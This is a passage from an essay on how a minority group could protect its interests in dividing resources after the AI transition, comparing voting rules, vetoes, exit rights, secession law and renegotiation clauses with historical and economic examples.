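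In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people do this. They asked 130 participants in Nuremberg to choose voting rules for groups of five. Each participant saw the possible gains and losses from a proposal but did not yet know their own. For example, each member might have a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. The participant then chose how many of the five votes the proposal would need to pass.

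The best threshold depends on how much each loser would lose compared with how much each winner would gain. In the example, two losers would lose €10 between them and three winners would gain only €6, so the proposal should need four votes. The required share of votes should be the average loss divided by the sum of the average loss and the average gain, with the resulting number of votes rounded up. By this formula, C's 15 people should be able to block a proposal if each of them would lose more than about 5.7 times what each of the other 85 would gain.

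The participants made this choice for 21 different sets of gains and losses. They picked the best rule 34 percent of the time. In 23 percent of cases they gave the minority too little protection, and in 27 percent too much. In the other 16 percent they protected the wrong minority, such as by letting a few people who would gain slightly impose large losses on the rest. If the groups had used the chosen rules and everyone had voted sincerely, they would have realised 63 percent of the available benefit. Simple majority rule in every case would have achieved 59 percent, so letting people design their own protection helped only a little. More than half of the lost benefit came from protecting the wrong minority.

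This is modest evidence for choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, and C's problem is harder. The participants knew the exact odds and were equally likely to end up on the losing side, but A, B and C already know which of them is the minority.

### What a veto does to the default

Buchanan and Tullock concentrate on the harm that decisions do to people who opposed them, but blocking a decision can be just as harmful. In *Political Argument* (1965), the philosopher Brian Barry gives the example of five people sharing a railway compartment that has no sign about smoking. Requiring unanimity favours whoever prefers the default, so one smoker can decide for all five if smoking is allowed unless everyone agrees to ban it, and one non-smoker can if smoking is banned unless everyone agrees to allow it.

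The same goes for a veto over the 100 units. If building requires all three groups to agree, C can keep everything as wilderness and has no reason to negotiate. If anyone may build until all three agree to stop, either A or B can veto every nature reserve.

A and B would probably not accept a rule that gave C all 100 units, or obey it for long if they could break it. This problem is familiar in states that share power between ethnic groups. C might do better with a weaker veto that the others would accept.

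One such veto, the proportional veto, applies when there are many options. If the groups are choosing among twenty plans for space, it would let C rule out the three or so it hates most, and A and B could choose among the rest. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, propose a family of rules that range from weak to strong protection of this kind, and find that the strongest protection greatly reduces overall welfare.

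How often people would need to use such a veto is partly an empirical question. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tests several methods on real preference data, including answers about moral dilemmas. Under one method, voters would typically have needed about 1.9 to 2.6 times the standard allowance of vetoes to block the selected option. Some datasets contained options that everyone approved of, which no number of vetoes could block. People with different values may therefore find acceptable compromises more often than the three-group example suggests. But A and B could still defeat a proportional veto by submitting twenty almost identical plans to build on everything, so C would need a say in which plans reach the vote.

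### Who gets a vote

All these calculations assume a fixed list of voters. Suppose the three groups decide that digital minds deserve a say and reserve 20 percent of the votes for them as a fourth group, D. The other groups' shares shrink in proportion, to 36 percent for A, 32 for B and 12 for C. C's share falls by only 3 points, but C loses all its voting power, because any two of A, B and D now have a majority and C cannot win with any single partner. Its Banzhaf index falls from one third to zero, while A, B and D have a third each. This happens even if D has nothing against C.

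A reserved share at least limits the power that digital minds could gain by copying themselves. A million digital minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber 8 billion humans in 13 months. A law could make copies share the original mind's vote, but people would disagree about when a copy had become someone else. Two copies are nearly the same person after an hour apart, but probably not after fifty years.

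Digital minds may also vote as their makers intended. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that much past moral progress came from excluded groups campaigning for themselves. Digital beings may be unable to do this if developers train them to endorse their situation, however bad it is. If A trained a million minds to be content and to favour building on everything, giving them the vote would strengthen A and might do nothing for the minds. Denying them the vote would leave them with no say, and with no protection unless some floor was guaranteed. Parents also influence how their children vote, but they cannot choose a child's opinions in advance or make a million copies of the child.

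In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill extends his preference for temporary laws to early decisions about AI rights. This is sensible for many rights but difficult for the vote. If digital minds take part in deciding whether to renew their right to vote, they may already be numerous enough to determine the result. If only humans take part, they can refuse to renew a right that was supposed to protect digital minds from them.

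Animals and future people cannot vote, so someone has to speak for them. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) considers AI delegates that stand in for absent voters. An absent human can later object to how the delegate voted, but a wild animal cannot. One guardian of wild animals might want as much wilderness as possible, while another might think that most wild animals suffer badly and that there should be fewer of them. If the 20 percent reserved for D went to the first guardian, C would have an ally, and together they would hold 32 percent of the votes. If it went to the second, C would have no power and a new opponent, so the choice of guardian would matter more to C than C's own vote.

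Future people raise a stranger problem, because today's decisions determine who they will be. If A and B fill 85 units with people who enjoy living there, those people will be glad that A and B won, but they will never exist if C keeps the units wild. A proxy who counted the votes of everyone who would be born under each plan would tend to favour the plan that created the most people, against C's wishes. A proxy could avoid this by giving future people a fixed share of the votes, but couldn't use their numbers to decide how large that share should be.

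Proxies also depend on the people who appoint them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to comment on bills and request time to examine them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another, and future generations could not vote out the members responsible.

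## Exit: what a right to leave protects

If C keeps losing votes, it may prefer to leave A and B and live by its own rules elsewhere. A right to leave works however few votes C has and whoever sets the agenda, so it seems to protect a small group better than any voting rule, provided the group has somewhere to go and something to live on. The right to leave does not itself provide these.

### Many communities under one framework

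The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of exit in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all, and asked readers to imagine one that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra. Under his framework, anyone may found a community and try to attract members, but nobody may force others to join or stay. Communities can still be strict, so a commune may insist on equal sharing and refuse to exempt members who want to stay.

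Nozick also has an argument for readers who think one kind of society *is* best. He argues that people are too complicated for anyone to design that society from theory alone, but that they could find it by trying many communities and leaving the ones they dislike. This resembles Goldstein and Salib's argument that democracy corrects errors, except that people leave a community instead of voting a government out.

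The framework draws on a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world, including other people, by imagining it, but those people can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. Nobody could rule as an exploiting monarch for long, because everyone else would move to an identical world without him. A world lasts only if no group of its members could all do better on their own. Economists call the divisions of goods that pass this test the *core*.

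People who leave an imagined world need not take anything with them, because the world they go to comes with its own resources. In the real world, people who leave need to take resources with them. Nozick asks what they may take but leaves the question open. How much a right to leave protects the three groups depends almost entirely on the answer. Suppose the groups care only about how many units they get, and the 100 units are worth the same whether the groups live together or apart.

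| What a departing group takes | Divisions that no group would leave |
|---|---|
| A share in proportion to its numbers | Only 45, 40 and 15 |
| Nothing | Every division, including those that give C nothing |
| Everything, if it contains most of the people | None |

In the first case, the right to leave amounts to a share settlement, because C would reject anything below 15 units. In the second case, A and B can keep everything, and C gains nothing by leaving. In the last case, A and B could leave C behind and take 50 units each. But C could then offer A 60 units to abandon B, and B could outbid C.

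Courts have faced the second case. Hutterites are a Christian group who own their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada denied expelled members of one colony a share of its assets. They could at least look for work in the rest of Canada, but if A and B owned every star within reach, C's members might have no outside economy to join.

Nozick suggests an arrangement between leaving with a full share and leaving with nothing. People who join a community could insist on a contract that pays them compensation if the community later abandons an agreed structure, and they could use the money to leave. C might accept 5 units if it leaves for its own reasons and 15 if A and B have changed the rules. This would protect C against broken promises but not against rules that were bad from the start, and C would have to get the contract while A and B still wanted it to join.

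### How exit affects voice

The economist Albert Hirschman studied how departures affect the people who stay. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguished between leaving a failing organisation and staying to complain. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) applied the distinction to governments. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, for example, families who disliked a chief would join another band. Such arrangements lasted where there were few people and plenty of unclaimed land. They also gave people little practice in settling disputes politically, and these societies eventually could not withstand centralised states.

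The threat that people will leave can make rulers behave better. Montesquieu thought that bills of exchange, which let merchants move wealth abroad without being seen, had forced princes to govern more wisely. Hirschman points out that the same mobility lets the rich block taxes and social reforms. People without much wealth often find it harder to leave, so a right to leave that everyone holds may mainly benefit people who are already powerful.

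Rulers can respond to departures by improving conditions or by trapping people. In the late 1950s, about 15 in every 1,000 people were leaving Ireland each year, and the government adopted a plan to develop the economy so that more would stay. East Germany was also losing people, and it built the Berlin Wall. Both governments saw the loss as a threat. If AI did most of the work, A and B might not mind losing C, and would then have no reason to treat it better or lock it in.

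In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can prevent a harmful departure by changing their policies, and members with voice receive part of the resulting gain. Suppose the three groups produce 100 units a year together, but A and B would produce 80 without C, and C would produce 8 alone. Staying together then produces 12 more units than separating. If C has no voice, A and B need to give it only slightly more than 8 to keep it. If C has enough voice to claim half of those 12 units, it gets 14. But if AI let A and B produce 92 units without C, there would be no gain to share, and C would get 8 with or without a voice.

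Exit can also weaken voice, because the people most willing to protest may be the first to leave. Hirschman notes that many actual or potential socialists and anarchists emigrated from Europe before the First World War, and that in Italy the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. He suggests that these departures may have made it safer for governments to extend the vote to those who stayed.

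C could lose its power suddenly. If ten of its 15 members leave, A has exactly half of the remaining 90 votes and still needs a partner, so C's Banzhaf index falls only from one third to one fifth. If an eleventh leaves, A has 45 of 89 votes and can decide everything alone. B and C then both have no power, so B has a reason to care whether C's members stay.

Leaving and protesting can also reinforce each other. Hirschman (1993) describes how emigration and mass demonstrations together brought down the East German government in 1989. But if C objects to what A and B do elsewhere, it loses its vote on the matter by leaving.

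### Lasting cultures and open borders

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, asks whether Nozick's framework could survive AGI. The article builds on Robin Hanson's division of a utopia's design into its "garden" (its inner life), its "wall" (its dealings with outsiders), and the larger "world" around it. Ramsahoye turns the first two into variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community keeps its culture as newcomers arrive and children grow up. *Membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas can cross its borders. Combining high and low values of each gives four possible futures.

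| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures last** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: many separate communities that nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities, with free movement between them |
| **Cultures fade** | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identity and cannot renew it | Monocultural takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Ramsahoye hopes for uplift, but a section by Aaron Aggarwal explains why it may be hard to achieve. AI could make propaganda or persuasive ideas so powerful that communities close their borders and filter information to protect themselves. These measures would also trap their members and hide the alternatives from them. A defence that kept out manipulation but let people and honest arguments through would solve this, but Aggarwal leaves open whether anyone could build one.

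This describes possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. It also uses a single measure of permeability for movement in and out, which a right of exit should treat separately. C could let every member leave while restricting who and what comes in. But those restrictions can also discourage leaving, because members who never hear about life elsewhere are unlikely to go looking for it.

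Ramsahoye wants people to be able to found new communities as well as move between existing ones, but notes that states own nearly all the land. Space could provide new territory, though a ban on leaving the solar system would prevent that for as long as the ban lasted.

### A place, a living and protection

Nozick's communities may refuse applicants, so someone with a right to leave may still have nowhere to go. Ramsahoye therefore pairs freedom of exit with freedom of entry. But if C had to admit everyone, 16 people who wanted to build could move into its wilderness and outvote its 15 members. A better rule might let communities choose their members but guarantee anyone they all reject a place in some common territory. Setting aside the resources that territory needs would be another small settlement of shares.

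The difficulty of leaving also affects people who never leave. Suppose a member of a community rates her present life at 8 and life elsewhere at 12, but the difficulty of moving would reduce that 12 to 7. She stays, and the rulers can make her life worse without losing her as long as it remains above 7. Bader makes the general point in *The framework for utopia* that people may stay somewhere because moving is expensive or because someone forces them to. Stable membership is therefore poor evidence that people approve of a community, unless they can leave easily and safely.

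After leaving, C would need protection from the groups it had left. Nozick assigns this to a central authority that would stop communities from invading each other, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. He says he has nothing new to add on how to control an authority with that much power. Hanson sees the same problem of control as a danger in any guardian of the long reflection.

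The guardian would also need funding. Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, argues that Nozick would have done better to choose anarchy over a minimal state. According to a blog post on his essay, *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, one of his reasons is that taxes might crush communities that produce little surplus. C's wilderness produces nothing. If C had to give up 2 percent of its remaining territory in taxes every year, it would lose nearly two thirds of it in 50 years.

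If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, distance might protect communities from attack without the guardian. It would protect a cruel community just as well, since nobody could reach the people inside.

### Members who cannot leave

C needs protection from A and B, but its members may also need it from C. Kukathas argued in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a group may run its affairs as it likes as long as its members are free to leave. He thinks they can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by doing so. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that members must realistically be able to use this right. In many patriarchal groups, girls receive less education than boys, marry young and grow up believing that another life is not for them, so they may be the least able to leave even though they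 may have the strongest reasons to.

Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013). A summary of the book it appeared in says that the right to leave depends on the group, the surrounding society and the position of the person who wants to leave. This description fits Okin's view better than his. If the right is meant to protect people from their own group, it fails when those most at risk cannot use it. But every upbringing makes some choices harder, so an authority that could intervene wherever exit was difficult could intervene almost anywhere. C might reasonably fear that A and B would use Okin's argument as an excuse to break it up.

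The two kinds of protection also draw on the same resources. If each of C's members can leave with one unit and five of them do, C's wilderness shrinks from 15 units to 10. If they must leave with nothing, C can preserve all of it, but dissenters may lack the means to go. The Canadian court ruled for the colony and against its former members. A settlement could instead give each person a separate allowance for leaving, with contributions from all three groups, so that C's members would not have to take it out of the wilderness.

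### Children and minds made to stay

Nozick thought that children must somehow learn about other ways of life, and saw that a strict community would not want them to know about a permissive one a hundred miles away. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, despite a state law that required attendance until 16. The decision protected a minority from the majority, but it may also have left some Amish children less prepared for life outside their community.

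A community that can design its members has less need to hide anything. Ramsahoye warns that states could use AI to create people whose values are designed to fit the community, so that they would never want to leave. Nozick had noticed the same problem in his thought experiment, since someone could imagine a world of slaves who most want to live there and whom no rival world could attract. He therefore ruled out imagining people in such a way that they would, as far as the imaginer knew, most want to stay.

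Developers could follow a similar rule and never deliberately train a mind to prefer its own community. But they could get around it by making a thousand minds with randomly varied preferences and copying only the ten that wanted to stay. The whole population would then be content without developers having designed anyone's preferences. The rule would also have to cover this kind of selection, which would be hard because human communities also shrink when unhappy members leave and grow when contented ones have children.

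Finnveden and colleagues proposed testing for corrupted values by asking an earlier copy of the mind, but this would not help if the mind had these preferences from the beginning. Protection against cruelty would then require minimum standards that applied everywhere, whether or not the minds wanted to leave, such as the rules against slavery and torture in the AI 2040 epilogue.

Unlike a person, a digital mind that does want to leave could move to another community while its old one kept a copy. Its right to leave would therefore have to include the power to delete that copy or take custody of it, and someone would have to verify that no other copies remained.

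### Who may intervene

Ramsahoye would allow targeted, nonviolent intervention by outsiders where a regime uses the principle of non-interference to trap its members. Such interventions are hard to do well, even with good intentions. In 2008 Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of forced underage marriage and abuse. Some of the women did not want to go. The state's supreme court soon agreed that officials had not justified removing all the children, and most returned. But some of the danger was real, and a jury later convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls.

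Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, objects that theorists pose too narrow a choice because they ignore how the state itself helps make women and girls vulnerable. Outsiders sometimes create the dependence they later want to rescue people from. For example, if the guardian of a space settlement dealt only with C's leaders, those leaders would control every member's money and contact with the outside. If the guardian instead gave each member a separate account and a private way to ask for help, it would have less need to send in officials.

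### Lessons from secession law

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991) that constitutions should not include a right to secede, even though secession is sometimes morally justified. If a region can leave at any time, it can threaten to do so whenever it loses an argument. Ordinary decisions then put the country's survival in question, and people have less reason to compromise or invest in common projects. A promise to stay lets everyone cooperate without fearing that the country will break up.

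The argument is strongest when the departing group would take something the others need. If C's 15 units contained the only convenient source of fuel, C could control the other 85 by threatening to leave. The argument is weaker if C wants empty space that nobody else relies on. A group with no legal way to leave may also decide to fight, which would be especially bad when both sides have advanced weapons.

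Canada's Supreme Court took a middle position in 1998, three years after Quebec narrowly voted against sovereignty. It ruled that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, but that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for secession on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The talks would have to take account of minorities, including Indigenous peoples in Quebec, many of whom wanted to remain in Canada. The court left politicians to decide what counted as a clear majority, and it did not say what would happen if the talks failed. Under a rule like this, A and B would have to negotiate with C, but the talks could go on for decades without any agreement.

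Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a member state that wants to leave gives notice, and by default the treaties stop applying to it after two years if the parties have not reached a withdrawal agreement. They can extend the deadline only if the departing state and all the others agree. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after several extensions. The clause guaranteed Britain's right to leave but not favorable terms. The prospect of leaving without a deal put particular pressure on Britain because it traded more with the rest of the EU, relative to its size, than the EU did with it.

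Britain also kept its own territory, so Article 50 did not need to say what a departing state could take. C has nothing comparable, because nobody yet owns the 100 units. If its exit clause copied Article 50 and the talks failed, C would be free to leave after two years but would have no right to any of the units.

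## Renegotiation: what survives a shift in power

People who dislike an agreement may want to rewrite it instead of leaving. A right to renegotiate lets them correct mistakes and adapt to unforeseen events. But new terms usually reflect who is strong during the talks, and the AI transition could leave C much weaker than it was at signing.

### Why parties leave terms open

A power company that signs a forty-year contract for coal cannot list every event that might matter. Even if it could, a court might be unable to tell which event had occurred. Starting in 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of such *incomplete contracts*. In their theory, when a contract doesn't cover an event, the owner of an asset decides how to use it, within whatever limits the contract does set. They called this the *residual right of control*.

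Residual rights affect what people do long before any dispute. Suppose C could spend 6 units restoring a damaged region, which would then be worth 10 units more to C, and the agreement does not mention restoration. If C owns the region, it does the work and gains 4 units. If A may decide everything the agreement leaves out, A can wait until C has spent the 6 units and then demand half of the 10-unit benefit for letting the project continue. C would spend 6 units and get back 5, so it never starts. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

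A procedural settlement that omits the distant galaxies therefore still gives somebody control of them. If a majority decides every matter the settlement does not cover, A and B together hold the residual rights. The theory also assumes that courts will protect owners, and a large shift in power could remove that protection.

Leaving terms open can still make an agreement possible. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because, as Forethought notes, the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. When the 30 years ended in 1991, nobody called the review conference. The treaty had no expiry date, so it continued, and that same year its members agreed to ban mining. This precedent is encouraging for someone with C's values, because the continent stayed largely undeveloped while the members decided what to do. But mining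 there would have been difficult and expensive, and no country had become strong enough to take the whole continent.

### Promises a rising power cannot make

Wars destroy things both sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational governments fight them. James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one cause is that a government growing stronger cannot credibly promise restraint.

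Suppose A and B control resources that yield 100 units a year for twenty years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, and each would lose 200 units by fighting. War is therefore worth 800 units to each side and an equal split is worth 1,000, so both would rather share. But A's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year. B could then expect to win only 190 units in a war, less than it would lose by fighting, so it would have to accept whatever A offered. A can hand over all of this year's 100 units, but it cannot commit itself to sharing in the other nineteen years. B can therefore count on only 100 units from peace and expects 800 from war, so it attacks now, although an equal split would have been better for both.

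Neither side in this example has misjudged the other. Fearon writes that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it expects no attack. He finds some of this reasoning in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary not to press too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war, though it probably made Germany more willing to risk one.

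A small concession can create the same problem if it changes the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, in large part because its leaders expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Similarly, C might be wise to refuse A a single launch site or access to C's computer systems, even if A offered a lot in return. Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only under fairly special conditions, because two sides that can trade territory in small pieces can usually keep the balance of power steady.

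In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that power may shift too far and too fast for the parties to a bargain to adjust it. He uses this one mechanism to explain attacks by declining powers, first strikes made to gain an advantage, and disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

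C probably could not win a war in any case. Today it can withhold the workers, soldiers and votes that A and B need, but AI may soon replace the workers and soldiers. Although a slower transition would make fighting less likely, it could leave C just as weak at the end.

Fearon describes a partial remedy, in which a rising state gives away some sources of its new strength so that its rivals have less to fear. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A could similarly give C control of something that A will still need after the transition, such as part of the supply of computer chips. C would then keep some bargaining power as well as some resources. But A has a reason to agree only while C can still cause it trouble.

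### When a vote was worth more than a promise

During the nineteenth century, the rich people who governed most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did this to prevent revolution, and that they did not just promise future payments because the poor would not have believed them.

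Suppose a typical poor person receives 20 units a year. They would receive 60 if the rich paid as much tax as the economy allowed, and 40 a year after a revolution, which would destroy some of the country's wealth. The poor are well enough organised to revolt in only one year out of ten. In such a year, the rich can pay them 60, but the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The poor can then expect an average of only 24 units a year, so a revolution is better for them. If they get the vote instead, they can set the tax themselves and receive 60 every year.

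If the poor could revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments would average 56 units and the promise would be good enough. A promise is therefore credible when the threat of revolt is constant, but people demand something more lasting if the threat is brief. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may help explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. They have since corrected the formal proposition behind these results, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction, so the model's exact predictions deserve some caution. Britain fits the broad pattern reasonably well. It extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War accounts for part of the rise.

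People trusted a vote more than a promised share, which seems to strongly support a procedural settlement, but the vote worked because the new voters formed a majority. Acemoglu and Robinson remark in a footnote that giving the vote to some of the poor, but too few to form a majority, would have had no value as a commitment. C has 15 percent of the votes, so it is in that position whenever A and B vote together.

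The share that the poor distrusted was a series of payments that the rich would have to keep making. In the model, the rich cannot hand over land or factories instead. C is in a different position if it takes possession of its 15 units at the signing and can defend them, because A would then have to seize them rather than just stop paying. The history therefore counts against promised shares much more than against delivered ones.

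People can also lose the vote. The model assumes that the poor keep it once they have it, but Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many military coups in Latin America that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. Nineteenth-century voters could defend their rights partly because employers and armies needed them. C's members would lack that protection if AI did their jobs.

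### Fifteen units or two

Suppose C can negotiate a share of 15 units today because A and B still need its cooperation, but could get only 2 after the transition. The three groups sign an agreement that gives C 15 units and lets them renegotiate in ten years. The table assumes that AI systems or some other authority reliably enforce whatever the agreement says.

| Who must consent to new terms | What happens if they fail to agree | What C has after the transition |
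|---|---|---|
| All three groups | Everyone keeps their existing holdings | At least 15 units |
| All three groups | The agreement lapses | About 2 units |
| Groups with a majority of the people | Everyone keeps their existing holdings | 2 units or fewer |
| All three groups | An arbiter sets new terms | Whatever the arbiter considers fair |

C has a veto in both of the first two cases, but the veto is worth 13 units more in the first. If the agreement lapses, C can refuse A's new offer, but it must then rely only on its own strength. Majority revision may be even worse for C than having no agreement. Without an agreement, C's remaining strength could win it 2 units, but an enforcer that obeyed the majority could make C give up those as well.

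If C can veto any new deal and keeps its existing holdings when talks fail, it is in much the same position as an owner. Suppose A wants C's region because it is close to home, and offers 20 units farther away. C can accept or refuse, just as it could if it held a share it could sell. Offering C this kind of renegotiation right therefore amounts to accepting a share settlement. But the veto protects only what C already holds, so if a procedural settlement has allocated nothing to C by the time talks begin, C still has nothing if they fail.

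A veto over the whole agreement gives a group more power than ownership does, because the group can also block exchanges between others. If A and B could each gain 5 units by swapping regions, C could demand some of that gain for its consent, even though the swap does it no harm. The groups could avoid this by letting each one veto only the changes that reduce its own holding.

Even that narrower veto would leave new resources unassigned. If explorers find another 900 units, C's 15 units fall from 15 percent of the total to 1.5 percent, and A and B may become rich enough to overpower it. C would be safer with a fixed percentage of whatever turns up.

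Vetoes can also preserve bad terms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its account of the research behind that year's economics prize, explains that inefficient institutions often persist because of a commitment problem. Suppose an old clause lets A run all weapons inspections. A joint system would make the three groups 20 units richer in total, but A would lose its influence. B and C could promise A 10 of those units, but A could not enforce the promise once it had given up the inspections. So A vetoes a change that could have benefited everyone.

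C also has reason to be wary of late talks because A may want different things by then. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that the same bargaining method can give very different results at different times. People who mostly want comfort and security today might be satisfied with a modest share. Once they are extremely rich, they will have those things and may still want something they can never have enough of, such as more galaxies. A would then be stronger and less willing to leave space alone.

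### Agreements with an end date

In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill discusses reauthorization clauses, which require major new laws to be renewed. He finds them most attractive where people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems, the use of space resources and the management of any project to build AGI.

A clause that makes a law expire unless it is renewed helps whoever would be better off without the law. If a law protects C's wilderness, C has to win every renewal. With a 90 percent chance of winning each one, C has a 59 percent chance of keeping the protection through five renewals. If the law gives A permission to build, C benefits from the expiry date because A has to keep finding support. Given its values, C would therefore like protections to continue by default and permissions to lapse, but a group that wanted to fill space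 with happy people could reasonably ask for the opposite.

MacAskill's alternative is for laws to expire after a set amount of computation. A law might end once the world's computers had done as much computation as they would have done in twenty years at the rate on the day of signing. It would last just under four years if that rate doubled every year, and about two years and five months if it doubled every six months. A pause in AI development would automatically give people more time before the law expired.

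But an expiry date based on computation is easier to manipulate than a calendar date. If A had become stronger and wanted new talks, it could run pointless calculations to bring the date forward, and if B wanted to delay them, it could hide some of its data centres. A clock based on computation would also run fastest when AI was changing the balance of power most quickly. C might then have to renegotiate at the worst time, which would harm it greatly if the old terms lapsed but only a little if they continued.

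In its essay on early agreements, Forethought discusses a related approach called "staged renegotiation". The first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within twenty years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if the first deal is a mistake. But Forethought warns that the new terms will favour whoever has become stronger, and that the parties may race to improve their positions before the deadline.

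Suppose A and B can each spend 10 units on weapons in the last year of their agreement. If only one does, it wins an extra 15 units from the other in the new agreement. If both do, neither gains an advantage and each has wasted 10 units. Each does better by spending, whether or not the other does, so both spend. Because they can foresee this, they may start arming years earlier, and the original agreement may collapse.

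A and B would have much less reason to race if the old terms continued until both consented to new ones, since having more weapons at the deadline would then gain them nothing. They could also renegotiate a tenth of the agreement every two years, so that no single deadline was worth an arms race. That might keep the peace between A and B, but C could still lose its 13 units over ten rounds of renegotiation.

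### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill's main example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under an interim agreement, which they replaced with a definitive one in 1973.

The interim text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), set out how permanent arrangements would replace it. A committee had to recommend them by January 1969, and the US government had to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. Whatever the conference decided, the new system had to keep the original aims, remain open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments, and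 give every member a chance to influence general policy. The interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them. A member could leave on three months' notice, but had to pay its debts and a contribution towards contracts already signed.

This default favoured the United States, which started with about 60 percent of the votes. An American company, COMSAT, also managed the system. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans needed partners with another 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. On some of those decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days without agreement, so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

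The definitive agreement capped the United States' share of the votes at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT, even though the United States could have defended its position by stalling. The new terms took effect three years later than planned. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), all sides had expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans accepted weak terms at first in return for later talks, which they would enter in a stronger position. The Americans were willing to give up influence later in order to start quickly. They also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them to be built, and they wanted goodwill during the Cold War.

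Intelsat is therefore good evidence that renegotiation can help weaker parties when power is moving towards them, but C expects power to move away from it. If A thinks it will be far stronger in ten years, it gives up very little by signing a ten-year agreement. It could offer C as many as 20 units for that period while expecting to leave C with 2 afterwards. C should be suspicious if A insists on an early expiry date. Forethought similarly notes that the United States might be less willing to give up later influence over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

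MacAskill nevertheless uses Intelsat as his main model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which proposes that the project avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Another Forethought note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, recommends an explicitly interim arrangement, partly because the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government. But if it did, nobody outside the project could make it renegotiate. Its managers could stall if the interim terms continued by default, and would still control the computers if the terms lapsed. Intelsat depended on its members because they had the right to own and operate their own ground stations. Members of an AGI project would likewise need to control something the project depended on and could not soon replace.

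### Threats

Shifts in power matter partly because they change how much harm each party can do. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this example to argue that extortion could destroy much of what people might otherwise gain from bargaining after AGI.

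Even rare threats could matter a lot if people carried them out. Suppose 99 percent of all resources go to good things and 1 percent to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh the good. Threats that nobody carries out can also do damage, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and may lose their resources to more ruthless people. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject in depth. Little research on it is public, because people worry that discussing threats could encourage them.

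They do not discuss whether fixed shares would help, but there is some reason to think so. In open talks, each party's result depends on what the others fear will happen if the talks fail, so a party can improve its result by becoming more dangerous. If the shares are already fixed and continue by default, nobody has to negotiate, and A gains less from frightening the others. A might still use threats when the groups first agree on the shares, but it will probably be less able to do harm then than after the transition.

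Fixed shares would not stop A from threatening C over something else. If C cares about digital minds, A could threaten to fill one of its own 45 units with suffering minds unless C hands over 5 of its 15. A group with no resources could still face a similar demand for its votes.

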